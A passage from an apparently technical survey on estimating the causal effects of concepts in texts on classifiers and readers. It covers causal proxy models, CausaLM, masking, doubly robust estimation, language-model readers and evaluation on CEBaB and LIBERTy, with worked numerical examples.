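The S-learner does only slightly better than giving every review the same answer, so it misses most of the variation between reviews. Adding the edited reviews to its training data hardly helps. Wu and colleagues conclude that the proxies do better because of the counterfactual loss rather than the extra data. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two, because the S-learner reduces each text to four labels and can't use anything else in the edits.

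The last row shows that the cosine distance makes some methods look better than they are. A network with random weights beats the S-learner on this measure because the network's estimate and the reference effect both subtract the explained model's actual output, f(x), so they partly agree whatever the network predicts. Suppose the explained model is certain of two stars before an edit and certain of four stars afterwards. A network that always gives each of the five ratings a probability of 0.2 would have a cosine distance of only 0.21. The S-learner doesn't have this advantage because it subtracts one of its own predictions from another. The proxies' low L2 errors are better evidence of their accuracy than their cosine distances are, since the random network does badly on L2 error.

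The hidden-state method depends much more on the swap loss than on the classifier that predicts labels from the slices. For BERT, removing the swap loss raises the L2 error from 0.45 to 0.79, while removing the classifier raises it only to 0.47. For GPT-2, picking a source text at random, whatever its concept value, raises the error from 0.41 to 0.58. Picking one by its predicted label works as well as using the human label, with an error of 0.39.

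The slices still don't separate the concepts completely. Wu and colleagues traced how individual words affected the prediction through each slice, using a review that mentioned loud music, tasteless decorations, friendly waiters and delicious pasta. "Loud" counted strongly against the restaurant through the noise slice, as expected, but "delicious" counted in its favour through the service slice. In another test, they replaced the food slice with one from reviews that didn't mention food. This weakened the correlation between the food label and the predicted rating by 57.5%, but it also changed the correlations for other aspects.

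### What a proxy learns from its pairs

When the same text and token can lead to different counterfactuals, the proxy minimizes the cross-entropy by predicting the average of the explained model's (softened) outputs for those counterfactuals. This can be an advantage because the individual effect is also an average over the texts that a diner might have written, and a proxy can learn that average from many similar reviews.

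But the average is over the training pairs, so any faults in the pairs affect it. When the pairs come from sampling, a review's partner depends only on the review's labels. With unlimited data, an input-based proxy would therefore return the average output for reviews with the new combination of labels. A regression with every interaction would do the same, and so would exact matching with unlimited matches.

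Gat and colleagues tested exact concept matching on their own BERT classifier. With one match, the L2, cosine and norm errors were 0.81, 0.58 and 0.45. Averaging ten matches reduced them to 0.68, 0.48 and 0.43. The proxy trained on sampled pairs had similar errors of 0.63, 0.46 and 0.39, so much of its advantage over a single match may come from averaging.

Like matching, the proxy is confounded by concepts that nobody labelled. In the example with unlabelled roads, a photograph with a bicycle, a car and a road scores 0.95. Its sampled partners have a bicycle and no car, but only 30% of them have a road, so their average score is 0.83. The proxy would estimate that removing the car lowers the score by 0.12, because in its training pairs the road often disappears along with the car. For a photograph with a bicycle and a car but no road, it would estimate an effect of 0.02. The true effect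 is 0.05 in both cases.

Good human edits would leave the road in place, which may be why proxies trained on them are much better. These proxies will still learn the editors' habits, and this error is hard to detect with *CEBaB* because the same group of crowdworkers wrote the test edits.

The ranking might change under a different standard, as it did for generated edits and matching. Toker and colleagues did not test the S-learner or causal proxy models on *LIBERTy*. A proxy would be hard to train on their data, since explanation methods get only 500 training texts per dataset and no counterfactuals. It would have to learn from sampled pairs, few of which would match exactly on six or more other concepts. Like exact matching, it would also estimate a direct effect instead of the total effect.

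### One proxy for each model

Gat and colleagues call the need to train a separate proxy for each model being explained "a major disadvantage". A developer choosing among five classifiers would need five proxies, plus a new one whenever a classifier was updated. The same edited or matched texts can be used for any number of models.

Editing can also be at least as accurate as the input-based proxy. For BERT, the T5 editor that Gat and colleagues trained on human edits had errors of 0.42, 0.28 and 0.23 with one edit per review, compared with 0.45, 0.35 and 0.24 for the proxy. The comparison is rough because the two teams trained their own classifiers and averaged the errors differently. The proxy's main advantage is speed, since it makes a single prediction instead of writing a new review word by word.

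Without special training, GPT-3 did nearly as well as the hidden-state proxy when it had good examples. Wu and colleagues gave it six pairs of human edits in each prompt, and its errors for a RoBERTa classifier were 0.48, 0.39 and 0.28, compared with the proxy's 0.47, 0.39 and 0.29. The proxies had a clearer lead when both methods learned from sampled pairs. In a published example, GPT-3 imitated those pairs by writing a largely new review instead of editing the old one.

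### Replacing the original model

Wu and colleagues suggest using the proxy in place of the original model, so that the network making the predictions can also explain them. They support this with two tests. On the rating task itself, the hidden-state proxies trained on human edits had nearly the same F1 scores as the originals:

| Architecture | Original model | Hidden-state proxy |
|---|---|---|
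| BERT | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| RoBERTa | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| LSTM (an older type of network) | 0.60 | 0.59 |

These scores compare predictions with the true ratings, not with the original model's predictions. Two classifiers that are each right 70% of the time could disagree on as many as 60% of the reviews. The copying loss makes that much disagreement unlikely, but measuring agreement directly would be a better test of the copy. Classifiers with similar accuracy can also respond differently to a concept, as DeBERTa and Qwen did in the violence data.

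The other test measures how well a proxy predicts its own response to edited reviews. Wu and colleagues report that both forms of proxy explain themselves better than they explain the original model. For the hidden-state proxies trained on human edits, the L2 error falls from 0.41 for the original to 0.36 for the proxy itself with GPT-2, and from 0.54 to 0.42 with the LSTM. But for input-based proxies trained on sampled pairs, the two errors are the same to two decimal places for RoBERTa and GPT-2.

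Replacing the original model with the proxy is a reasonable answer to Gat and colleagues for a developer who has not yet released a model and can test the proxy as thoroughly as the original. It doesn't help an applicant whom the original model has already rejected, or an auditor who has to report on another company's model. The proxies of Wu and colleagues are also as large as the originals, although *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes causal proxies as simpler, inherently interpretable models. Only the reserved slices have a known purpose, and they still mix concepts to some extent.

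### Removing a concept by retraining

*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021), an earlier method, changes the network further. It continues training BERT so that a chosen concept can no longer be predicted from its representation of a text, but selected control concepts, which are possible confounders, still can. The loss is L_language + L_control − λ L_concept, where the minus sign trains BERT to make the concept hard to predict. The method then trains a new classifier on the altered representation and estimates the concept's effect as the average absolute difference between the new classifier's predictions and the original's. The paper tests this on template sentences about people's moods, where swapping names and pronouns gives the true effect. When gender was unrelated to mood in the training data, its true effect was 0.086 and the estimate was 0.125. For race, the figures were 0.014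 and 0.046 when it was unrelated to mood, and 0.345 and 0.332 when the two were strongly correlated. A method that removed the concept without protecting the controls gave much larger estimates, from 0.313 to 0.650 across all the gender and race tests.

These estimates are close to the true effects, but the method compares two classifiers, and the new one can learn to use something else in place of the missing concept. The apple classifier scores crates 0.74 with a blue sticker and 0.26 without, so the sticker's effect is 0.48. If we removed the sticker from the representation and kept bruises as a control concept, a new classifier would learn to use the bruises, scoring bruised crates 0.80 and sound ones 0.20. The two classifiers' scores would differ by only 0.06 for the 90% of crates that have both a sticker and bruises or neither, and by 0.54 for the rest. The average difference would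 be 0.9 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.11, less than a quarter of the sticker's effect on the original classifier. This average measures how much the predictions would change if the wholesaler switched to a classifier that couldn't use stickers.

*CausaLM* also estimates only the effect of removing a concept, so it can't compare good service with bad. It did not beat exact concept matching on the restaurant reviews, and Abraham and colleagues suggest that success there may depend on a close connection to the original model. The causal proxies are separate networks too, but they are trained to match the original's outputs on both real and counterfactual texts. In the apple example, a proxy trained on photographs with the stickers edited out would have to predict the original classifier's drop from 0.74 to 0.26, even though the bruises remain.

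## Text as a treatment, and what carries over to language models

Social scientists also estimate the effects of concepts in texts, but on people rather than classifiers. In a typical experiment, respondents read a candidate's biography and rate the candidate from 0 to 100, and the researcher wants to know whether mentioning military service raises the rating. But respondents read the mention as part of a whole biography, whose length, tone and account of the candidate's career may also affect the rating.

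### From a text to a latent treatment

In *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) use a codebook function, g, to turn each text into a value. Here g is 1 if the biography mentions military service and 0 if it doesn't, so many different biographies get the same value. A property like this is a latent treatment, meaning a researcher can change it only by changing the text.

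The codebook can be a set of instructions for human coders, a word list or a trained classifier. A codebook for identifying lawyers, for example, could check for "attorney", "JD" and "law school". Egami and colleagues argue that there is no single correct codebook, because different research questions need different ones.

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 100 biographies to respondents, then compares the average ratings of biographies that do and don't mention military service. To interpret the difference as the effect of military service, Egami and colleagues add an assumption called sufficiency, which is that people respond equally, on average, to any two texts with the same codebook values. The assumption fails if two biographies both mention service but one adds that the candidate was dishonourably discharged.

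### Why random assignment of texts is not enough

Random assignment makes the people who read one kind of text similar to those who read the other kind. It does nothing to make the texts similar. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, show that comparing averages gives the right answer if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The unmeasured properties of the texts are unrelated to the measured one.
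- The unmeasured properties have no effect on the average response.

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers show people randomly chosen campaign advertisements to find out whether negative ones reduce turnout, but nobody has recorded which advertisements are about policy.

| Advertisement | Share of advertisements | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, about policy | 10% | 39% |
| Negative, not about policy | 30% | 35% |
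| Not negative, about policy | 40% | 50% |
| Not negative, not about policy | 20% | 40% |

Negativity lowers turnout by 11 points in policy advertisements and by 5 points in the others. Half of the advertisements are about policy, so the average effect is −8 points. But average turnout is 36.0% after negative advertisements and 46.7% after the rest, a difference of −10.7 points. This comparison exaggerates the effect because policy content raises turnout and negative advertisements are less often about policy.

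The figure of −10.7 measures the effect of giving readers documents that have a property, which Neubrander and colleagues distinguish from the effect of the property itself. A campaign choosing which of its existing advertisements to broadcast needs to know the first effect. For the classifier of street photographs, the corresponding figures for cars are a conditional expectation score of 0.73 and a causal effect of 0.05.

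Lin and colleagues call the effect of the property itself an isolated effect. They define it by using the same distribution for the rest of the text with and without the property. If that distribution is the one in the original collection, the definition matches that of Goyal and colleagues, who overwrite one concept and leave the others as they were drawn.

Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles with text-based experiments from two political science journals. In 66% of the 29 survey experiments, another property could have varied along with the treatment. 97% used only one text for each condition, so the result might hold only for that text. Fong and Grimmer recommend writing many versions of each text. Researchers can then also adjust for other properties after the experiment, since every such confounder is in the text and can be labeled. They warn against adjusting for consequences of the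 treatment, such as the hostile tone of a negative advertisement.

### Why the codebook needs separate data

Researchers often develop a codebook by reading the texts or training a model on them. Egami and colleagues identify two problems with using the same data to estimate the effect.

One is overfitting. A researcher who tries many codebooks will probably find one that shows an effect by chance.

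The other is that one person's result can depend on who else received the treatment. In their example, the texts are the respondents' answers. Two people would write about a candidate's morals if treated and about taxes if not. Two others would write about polarization if treated and about immigration if not. If only the first two receive the treatment, the researcher sees answers only about morals and immigration and may create only those two categories. If one person from each pair receives it, all four topics appear. The way the researcher codes the first person's answer therefore depends on which other people were treated.

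The solution is to split the data at random, develop the codebook on one part, and use the other part only once, to estimate the effect. In an experiment on attitudes to immigration, Egami and colleagues discovered from the second part that some of their topic labels were inaccurate. They followed the rule and ran a new experiment with 1,000 people instead of changing the labels.

### Intent, perception and label

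Many questions about texts concern documents that were not randomly assigned. In *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020) study whether polite complaints about financial products get faster responses. They distinguish between the politeness the writer intended, the politeness the reader perceived and the politeness a classifier predicts.

The goal is to estimate how telling writers to be polite would affect how quickly readers respond. But the reader decides how quickly to respond, so the effect of perceived politeness is estimated instead. This requires assuming that readers perceive what writers intend, that the text contains all the confounders, and that texts with the same confounders can be either polite or impolite (overlap).

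In practice, researchers have only the classifier's labels. Among texts alike on their other properties, let ε₀ be the share of texts labelled polite that readers find impolite, and ε₁ the share of texts labelled impolite that readers find polite. If the label errors tell us nothing more about the outcome, then

effect measured with the labels = E[(effect of perceived politeness) × (1 − ε₀ − ε₁)]

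The errors shrink the estimate but can't reverse its sign, as long as the classifier does better than chance and politeness never helps in some texts while hurting in others.

The shrinkage can be large. In the bicycle and car example, suppose the bicycle labels are perfect but 10% of the car labels are wrong. Of the 500 photographs with a bicycle, 410 are labeled "car", and 5 of these contain no car. The other 90 are labeled "no car", and half of them do contain one. So ε₀ = 0.012 and ε₁ = 0.5, and the estimate is 0.05 × 0.488 = 0.024, about half of the true effect. The result is the same for photographs without bicycles. When 10% of the bicycle labels were wrong instead, the estimate rose to 0.46, because adjusting for a mislabeled confounder removes only part of its influence.

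Pryzant and colleagues tested their method, TextCause, on Amazon music reviews with simulated clicks. The method first finds positive reviews that a word list missed, then adjusts for the text with DistilBERT, a small language model. Across eight settings, the true effects ranged from 8 to 19 percentage points. TextCause was off by 0.4 points on average, compared with 3.6 for the raw difference.

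In a harder test, the true effect was −15.0 points. TextCause estimated +0.5, missing this large effect. Adjusting only for the type of product gave +6.3, which wrongly suggests a substantial positive effect. In other tests, every method had trouble when fewer than 80% of the labels were correct.

### Outcome regression, inverse weighting and doubly robust estimation

Most of the later methods use one of three estimators. Here, r₁(z) and r₀(z) are the predicted outcomes with and without the concept, given the adjustment set, and e(z) is the propensity score, P(C = 1 | Z = z).

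Outcome regression averages the S-learner's differences over all the texts:

average of r₁(zᵢ) − r₀(zᵢ)

Inverse weighting uses the actual outcomes yᵢ and gives more weight to texts that are unusual for their group:

average of Cᵢyᵢ / e(zᵢ) − (1 − Cᵢ)yᵢ / (1 − e(zᵢ))

Doubly robust estimation starts with the regression and uses the weights to correct its errors:

average of r₁(zᵢ) − r₀(zᵢ) + Cᵢ(yᵢ − r₁(zᵢ)) / e(zᵢ) − (1 − Cᵢ)(yᵢ − r₀(zᵢ)) / (1 − e(zᵢ))

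To see the correction at work, suppose a regression for the street photographs ignores bicycles. It predicts 0.865 for every photograph with a car and 0.135 for every photograph without one, so outcome regression gives 0.73. The correct propensity scores are 0.9 with a bicycle and 0.1 without. With these weights, the average outcomes are 0.525 with cars and 0.475 without, so the average errors of the regression are −0.34 and +0.34. The doubly robust estimate is

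0.73 − 0.34 − 0.34 = 0.05

If instead the regression is correct but the propensity score is wrongly set to 0.5 everywhere, the errors yᵢ − r(zᵢ) are all zero and the estimate is again 0.05. If both are wrong in these ways, the estimate stays at 0.73. None of the three estimators can correct for a confounder that is missing from Z.

When both models are only slightly wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors. This is useful with language models, which may learn the outcome slowly. But the weights become very large when e(z) is close to 0 or 1, which is a particular danger with text.

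### When the text reveals the treatment

A complaint's text determines whether it is polite, so adjusting for the complete text leaves no overlap, just as adjusting for a whole photograph does. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, call this violation apparent because the confounders may satisfy overlap even though the complete text doesn't.

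Their method discards information that only reveals the treatment:

1. Train a language model with separate outputs for the predicted outcome of each text if it were polite and if it weren't.
2. Keep only these two predictions as the adjustment set.
3. Estimate the probability of politeness from the two numbers.
4. Combine the predictions and probabilities in a doubly robust estimate of the effect on polite texts.

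In the car example, the two predictions are 0.95 and 0.90 for any photograph with a bicycle, and 0.10 and 0.05 for any photograph without one. The pair shows whether there is a bicycle but not whether there is a car, as the adjustment requires.

In simulations with Amazon reviews, the true effect was either 0 or 1. The method's average bias was at most 0.11, while outcome regression alone was off by up to 0.56. The method's 95% confidence intervals were too narrow, containing the true effect in 57% to 87% of runs, but outcome regression's intervals almost never contained it.

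On the complaints data, Gui and Veitch found that politeness raised the chance of a timely response by 20.0 percentage points, with an interval from 17.1 to 22.9. The earlier TextCause estimate was 10.3 points. The two teams followed the same data-preparation procedure, but their raw differences were already −3.8 and +3.0 points. The samples must therefore have differed, so the gap between the final estimates can't be attributed to the methods alone.

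Overlap can also deteriorate when the treatment isn't in the text. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, consider medical notes that describe patients before treatment. Irrelevant words can make treated and untreated patients look more different than they are. In a simulation where treatment depended on one hidden variable with good overlap, estimated propensity scores became more extreme as the number of proxies for that variable grew. To fix this, they select a small set of words and check whether the errors in predicting treatment are related to the errors in predicting the outcome. A relationship suggests the selection left out something important, but the absence of one doesn't prove the selection is sufficient.

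### Masking the treatment words

Neubrander and colleagues list four assumptions that must hold before we can adjust for a learned representation of a text. Three are versions of consistency, ignorability and overlap, with overlap required among texts that share a representation. The fourth is that the representation keeps all the information about the confounders that matters for the outcome. A representation detailed enough to do this may also capture the treatment. If it predicts the treatment almost perfectly, little overlap can remain, as the bound in the section on matching shows.

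A low error rate in predicting the treatment is a warning sign only if it is lower than the confounders alone would allow. Bicycles predict cars with a 10% error, so a representation that predicts cars with a 1% error must contain information about the cars themselves. A representation with a 30% error has lost some of the information about bicycles. With real texts, we don't know what error rate the confounders alone would give.

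Masking hides the words that define the treatment. After masking, "I loved this book" and "I hated this movie" differ only in the product. Neubrander and colleagues prove that if the remaining text adds no information about the treatment beyond the confounders, every propensity score stays within the range set by the confounders. For cars, this range would be 0.1 to 0.9.

The first masking experiment used simulated documents, each a mixture of topics. The true effect was 0.5, and the raw difference was off by 0.110. The table shows the bias over 1,000 runs.

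| Estimator | Full text | Treatment words masked | Treatment information erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome regression | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.110 |
| Inverse weighting | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.110 |
| Doubly robust | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.110 |

With the full text, 99.98% of the documents had propensity scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 1.7% after masking. The last column shows the results for LEACE, which removes everything in a representation that linearly predicts the treatment. LEACE restored overlap but brought back all of the original bias.

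We can see why by subtracting from each photograph's bicycle label the average for its group, which is 0.9 for photographs with cars and 0.1 for those without. The remainder is uncorrelated with cars, so adding it to a linear regression leaves the coefficient for cars at 0.73.

For language models, Neubrander and colleagues replace the treatment words with a placeholder during training, then run the trained model on the full texts. They use the full texts because the placeholders could reveal the treatment, for example if only treated texts contain treatment words. In four simulations with reviews of health products, between 87% and 98% of the texts had propensity scores in the desired range, compared with 2% to 6% for Gui and Veitch's method.

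Masking had the lowest mean squared error in three of the four simulations, but with a yes/no outcome and strong confounding, it reduced the bias only from 0.23 to 0.10. The simulations also somewhat favour masking because the researchers extracted the confounders from the masked reviews, so masking could not hide any of them. In real reviews, a word like "hated" may also carry information about the writer or the product.

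The method estimated that hedging in financial complaints had an effect of −0.6 percentage points on timely responses, with an interval from −3.5 to 2.3. TextCause estimated −2.2 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The masking result is a reason to doubt the TextCause estimate, though the true effect is unknown.

### Texts written by a language model

Researchers can also use a language model to write the texts for an experiment. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* describes a procedure that uses a sparse autoencoder to find features inside a language model that relate to a concept, such as civility in comments at council meetings. The procedure then strengthens one feature by different amounts while the model writes. The researchers generated 607,500 texts this way, using 81 combinations of feature and dataset.

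Strengthening a feature may change other properties of the text, so they adjust for an embedding of each text from which information about the treatment has been removed. They prove that the resulting bias is at most 2Lδ, where δ measures how much the other properties still differ between the groups and L measures how sensitive the outcome is to those differences. For example, with δ = 0.1 and L = 0.5, the bias would be at most 0.1.

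In their simulations, removing the treatment information greatly reduced the bias. However, they created the outcomes from the embeddings left after this removal, so the removed information couldn't affect them. This design can't detect the failure that Neubrander and colleagues found with LEACE, where the removed information included confounders.

In the *Supplementary Materials* to their work on generative AI and texts as treatments, Imai and Nakamura (2026) use data from an experiment with candidate profiles. Their method also has a language model write or regenerate the texts, but it adjusts using the model's internal representation, so it doesn't have to learn one from the finished texts.

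### When the reader is a language model

Suppose a language model now rates the candidates' biographies instead of people. Some of the difficulties in the original experiment disappear.

Reading one version of a biography can affect how a person rates another, so experiments usually compare different people. If ratings vary between people with a standard deviation of 20, detecting an effect of 2 points requires about 1,600 people in each group (for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level). A fixed model that keeps no memory between queries can rate both versions without this problem. If the effect varies between biographies with a standard deviation of 5, about 50 pairs are enough to detect the same effect. Testing hundreds of biographies is also easy, so there is little reason to rely on one text per condition.

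Confounding from outside the text also disappears, as it does for any fixed classifier. Egami and colleagues point out that, in the complaints data, members of minorities may get slower responses and may also write about different topics. But someone who runs a language model on those complaints controls all of its input.

Overlap remains a problem with language models because a polite complaint is polite whether a person or a model reads it. We still lack an impolite version of the same complaint, and writing one without changing anything else is just as hard when the reader is a model.

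As with human readers, what a model detects in a text can also differ from the text's label, but this matters less for an audit. Fong and Grimmer define the treatment by applying a codebook to the text alone, so a reader who misses the treatment has still received it. If a hiring model fails to detect a subtle mention of military service, its lack of response is part of the effect that an auditor wants to measure. The correction for label errors is relevant if the goal is to measure how the model responds to what it has detected.

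Using the same language model as both labeller and reader can produce an apparent effect where none exists. Imagine 1,000 complaints, half of them polite, and a model that approves half of each group, so politeness has no effect. Suppose the model also labels the complaints, and its only mistake is to label as polite 50 of the 250 impolite complaints it approves. It then approves 300 of the 550 complaints labelled polite (54.5%) and 200 of the other 450 (44.4%). The apparent effect is about 10 percentage points, although 95% of the labels are correct. The rule that label errors only shrink an estimate doesn't apply here because the errors are related to the outcome. Labels from people or from an unrelated model reduce this risk.

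Prompt wording is a new source of variation. Suppose mentioning military service makes a model 10 points more likely to answer yes to "Would you vote for this candidate?" but only 2 points more likely for "Would this candidate get your vote?" Using the same prompt for both versions of a biography prevents confounding, but each result holds only for its own prompt. As with the single-text problem, the remedy is to use many versions. With five prompts and a standard deviation of 4 points between their effects, the standard error of the average is at least 1.8 points, however many biographies we use.

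Language models may also give different answers to the same input. The best way to reduce this noise depends on the question. Suppose the model is about equally likely to answer yes or no, the individual effects have a standard deviation of 0.2, and we can make 1,000 queries. The table compares two ways of using them.

| Pairs of texts | Answers per text | Standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|---|
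| 500 | 1 | 0.033 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.042 |

To estimate an average effect, using more texts is better than collecting more answers per text. To measure the effect for one applicant, we have to repeat the query or read the probabilities directly, if the model provides them.

In several studies described earlier, including those of Reber and colleagues, Matton and colleagues, and Gat and colleagues, the reader is a language model. These studies use edited or matched texts rather than masking and doubly robust estimation, which is sensible when researchers can query the model as often as they like.

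Those other tools are more useful to an auditor who has a company's records of past applications and decisions but no access to its model. The auditor can't test edited applications and has to work with the existing ones, as the researchers did with the financial complaints. If the records omit something the model received, such as an applicant's test score, confounding from outside the text also returns.

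## Checking whether an estimate is right

An auditor who estimates a concept effect usually has no true value to compare the estimate with. The auditor can still test the method on concepts whose effects are obvious and on data for which researchers have worked out reference effects.

### Controls with an obvious answer

Goyal and colleagues propose two tests for their image generator. The positive control uses the class label as the concept. Turning a 3 into a 7 should greatly change a digit classifier's output, so a small estimate would suggest the generator has not learned what the digits look like. The negative control is a random dummy concept that each image has with probability 0.5, whatever its digit, so its effect should be close to zero.

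On the coloured digits, the positive control gave 0.152 and the negative control gave 0.003. Goyal and colleagues compare the 0.152 with 0.2, the largest possible mean absolute change with ten classes. If they used their formula for concepts with many values, which divides nine differences by ten, the maximum would be 0.18. We also wouldn't expect the effect to reach the maximum, because these classifiers respond to colour as well as shape.

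Goyal and colleagues warn that failing a test suggests a badly wrong estimate, but passing doesn't prove an estimate correct. The bicycle and car example shows why. Even the conditional expectation score, which makes no adjustment for confounding, passes both tests:

| Concept | True effect on the "bicycle" score | Conditional expectation score |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle (positive control) | 0.85 | 0.89 |
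| Coin toss (negative control) | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0.05 | 0.73 |

A coin toss is unrelated to everything in the photograph, so nothing can confound it. A harder negative control would be a dummy label assigned at random to 90% of the photographs with bicycles and 10% of the others. Its true effect is still zero, but the conditional expectation score would be 0.71. A method that adjusts for bicycles would pass this test. However, we can only build such a dummy from labelled concepts, so the method could still be wrong about cars if the classifier also responded to unlabelled roads.

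Goyal and colleagues report these tests only for the coloured digits, where both of their estimators were close to the true effects. For the coloured bars, where one estimator gave 0.04 instead of 0.39, we don't know whether the tests would have revealed the error.

### Putting an interval on the effect

An estimate also depends on which inputs happen to be in the sample. With n pairs of inputs, let d̄ be the average difference in output and s the standard deviation of the differences. An approximate 95% interval for the average effect is

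d̄ ± 1.96 · s / √n

Suppose we edit cars into or out of 400 photographs, and the score differences between the versions with and without cars average 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error is 0.10 / 20 = 0.005, so the interval runs from 0.04 to 0.06. Suppose we instead compare 400 photographs with cars to 400 different ones without, and half of each group contains bicycles. The standard error would then be about 0.03 and the interval would run from −0.01 to 0.11, because the scores vary so much depending on whether a photograph contains bicycles.

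The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, which is false if several come from the same original photograph. If the 400 pairs came from 100 photographs, with four edits each, and differences from the same photograph had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average would be 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large. The interval would widen to between 0.03 and 0.07. A bootstrap accounts for the correlation without a formula. We draw 100 photographs at random with replacement, keep all the edits of each, and recalculate the average. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval.

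Published margins of error may measure variation between training runs rather than between reviews. Abraham and colleagues report the effect of food on BERT's rating as 1.90 ± 0.03 stars, where 0.03 is the standard deviation over five training runs. If the effect varied between reviews with a standard deviation of one star, an average over 100 pairs would have a standard error of 0.10 from the choice of reviews alone. An auditor of one fixed model needs to know the variation between reviews. Describing all BERT classifiers trained in the same way also requires the variation between training runs.

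None of these intervals accounts for errors that push every estimate in the same direction. If roads are unlabelled, adjusting for bicycles gives an effect of 0.10 instead of the correct 0.05. A standard error of 0.005 would then give an interval from 0.09 to 0.11, and more photographs would only narrow it around the wrong value. Clumsy edits and wrong labels cause the same problem.

### The comparison on restaurant reviews

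Reference effects can reveal such errors. Abraham and colleagues used the human edits in *CEBaB* to test seven methods on a BERT classifier. One of them, the simple baseline described earlier, picks a random real review with the required combination of predicted labels. It scored best or tied for best on all three distances.

The losing methods included TCAV, CausaLM and ConceptSHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide credit among concepts. INLP, which repeatedly finds and removes the directions in a network that linearly predict a concept, tied with the baseline on cosine distance. Besides the baseline, only INLP and the S-learner reached the top score on any measure.

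The methods did not all receive the same information about each new review:

| Method | Labels of the other aspects | Direction of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling baseline, S-learner | Yes (predicted) | Yes |
| Conditional expectation score | No | Yes |
| TCAV, ConceptSHAP, CausaLM, INLP | No | No |

An estimate can be far off if the method doesn't account for the direction of the change. For a review that doesn't mention the food, adding praise raises BERT's rating by 0.82 stars on average, while adding a complaint lowers it by 1.00. A method that must give the same estimate for both changes does best with −0.09, which is 0.91 stars away from each. The best single estimate is off by 0.45 stars if the review already criticizes the food, and by 0.54 if it praises the food.

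Like CausaLM, INLP can estimate only the effect of removing a concept, which covers two of the six possible changes to an aspect. Abraham and colleagues used TCAV's directional derivatives as effect estimates, but a derivative is a rate of change, so its size needn't match the effect of a complete edit.

The comparison helps someone choose a method for predicting the effect of a particular edit. It is weaker evidence against the ideas behind the losing methods. Abraham and colleagues attribute much of the ranking to the methods' unequal access to information, and they suggest that INLP might beat the baseline if extended to use the information it lacked. The fairest contrast is between the baseline and the S-learner, which had the same information and produced similar results.

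### The ranking on *LIBERTy*

Toker and colleagues ran a newer comparison on three simulated datasets and five explained models. The table gives the average error for each dataset, where 0 is perfect. The last column gives order-faithfulness, the share of pairs of concept changes that a method ranks in the right order.

| Method | Violence | Medical posts | Job statements | All | Order-faithfulness |
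|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, fine-tuned embedding | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, exact concept values | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence embedding | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, DeBERTa without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
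| Edits by a language model | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (concept erasure) | – | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | 0.46 |

LEACE's figures come from only three of the explained models, because it needs access to their internal representations.

The fine-tuned embedding's first place is fairly secure. It had the lowest error in 11 of the 15 combinations of dataset and model, and tied in one. Even without DeBERTa, the explained model that most resembles the embedding, its average error would be 0.39, compared with 0.46 for the next best method. The tables give no intervals, so the gap between 0.44 and 0.45 may be due to chance. The ranking also depends on the model being explained. For GPT-4o's ratings of job statements, edits had the lowest error, 0.43.

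Even the best method makes large mistakes. It gets about a quarter of the comparisons in the wrong order, and its error for GPT-4o is between 0.46 and 0.50 on every dataset. When Toker and colleagues used it to list the three most important concepts for Qwen's predictions of violence, it included seniority instead of the nurse's department. Changing the department moves Qwen's output by 1.31 on average, almost exactly as much as changing gender, while seniority has an effect of 0.71.

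### Getting the order right

Gat and colleagues introduced order-faithfulness as a minimum requirement for explanations. A method is order-faithful if, on average over datasets, it scores one concept change higher than another exactly when the first has the larger causal concept effect. The scores don't have to match the sizes of the effects. A developer may need only the right order to check whether a hiring model gives more weight to gender than to experience.

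The order doesn't show whether any effect is large enough to matter, since even effects of 0.003 and 0.001 can be ranked. The definition also compares signed effects, so a change that lowers the output by 0.40 ranks below one that raises it by 0.01. Toker and colleagues avoid this in their global ranking by summing absolute effects.

ConceptSHAP, which they combined with TCAV's concept vectors, did particularly poorly in their global results. On the three models they trained, it put only 88 of 210 pairs of concepts in the right order, fewer than we would expect from guessing. The fine-tuned embedding got 183 right. This may be partly because ConceptSHAP measures how much a concept contributes to a model's accuracy rather than its effect on the output.

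A low score can also come from ties. If an edit leaves the output unchanged, two changes can get the same estimated effect, which counts as wrong unless the reference effects are also equal. Edits scored 0.10 for Llama on the medical posts, far below guessing. Without Llama, the average for edits would be 0.54 instead of 0.49.

Gat and colleagues proved a theorem with two parts. The first, covered earlier in the proof about hidden concepts, is that non-causal methods can rank concepts wrongly. The second is that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful for every data-generating process and every pair of concept changes.

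The appendix shows how much this second claim assumes. It defines an approximate counterfactual x̃ as one for which

f(x̃) = f(x(c′)) + ε, with E[ε] = 0

where x(c′) is the perfect counterfactual and ε is the error in the model's output. Averaging over inputs gives

E[f(x̃)] = E[f(x(c′))] + E[ε] = E[f(x) | do(C = c′)]

Subtracting the same average for the old value c gives the causal concept effect. The definition therefore guarantees that the estimates are correct on average, and correct values are always in the right order.

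Without that guarantee, let b₁ and b₂ be the average errors in the two estimated effects. Then

estimated gap = true gap + (b₁ − b₂)

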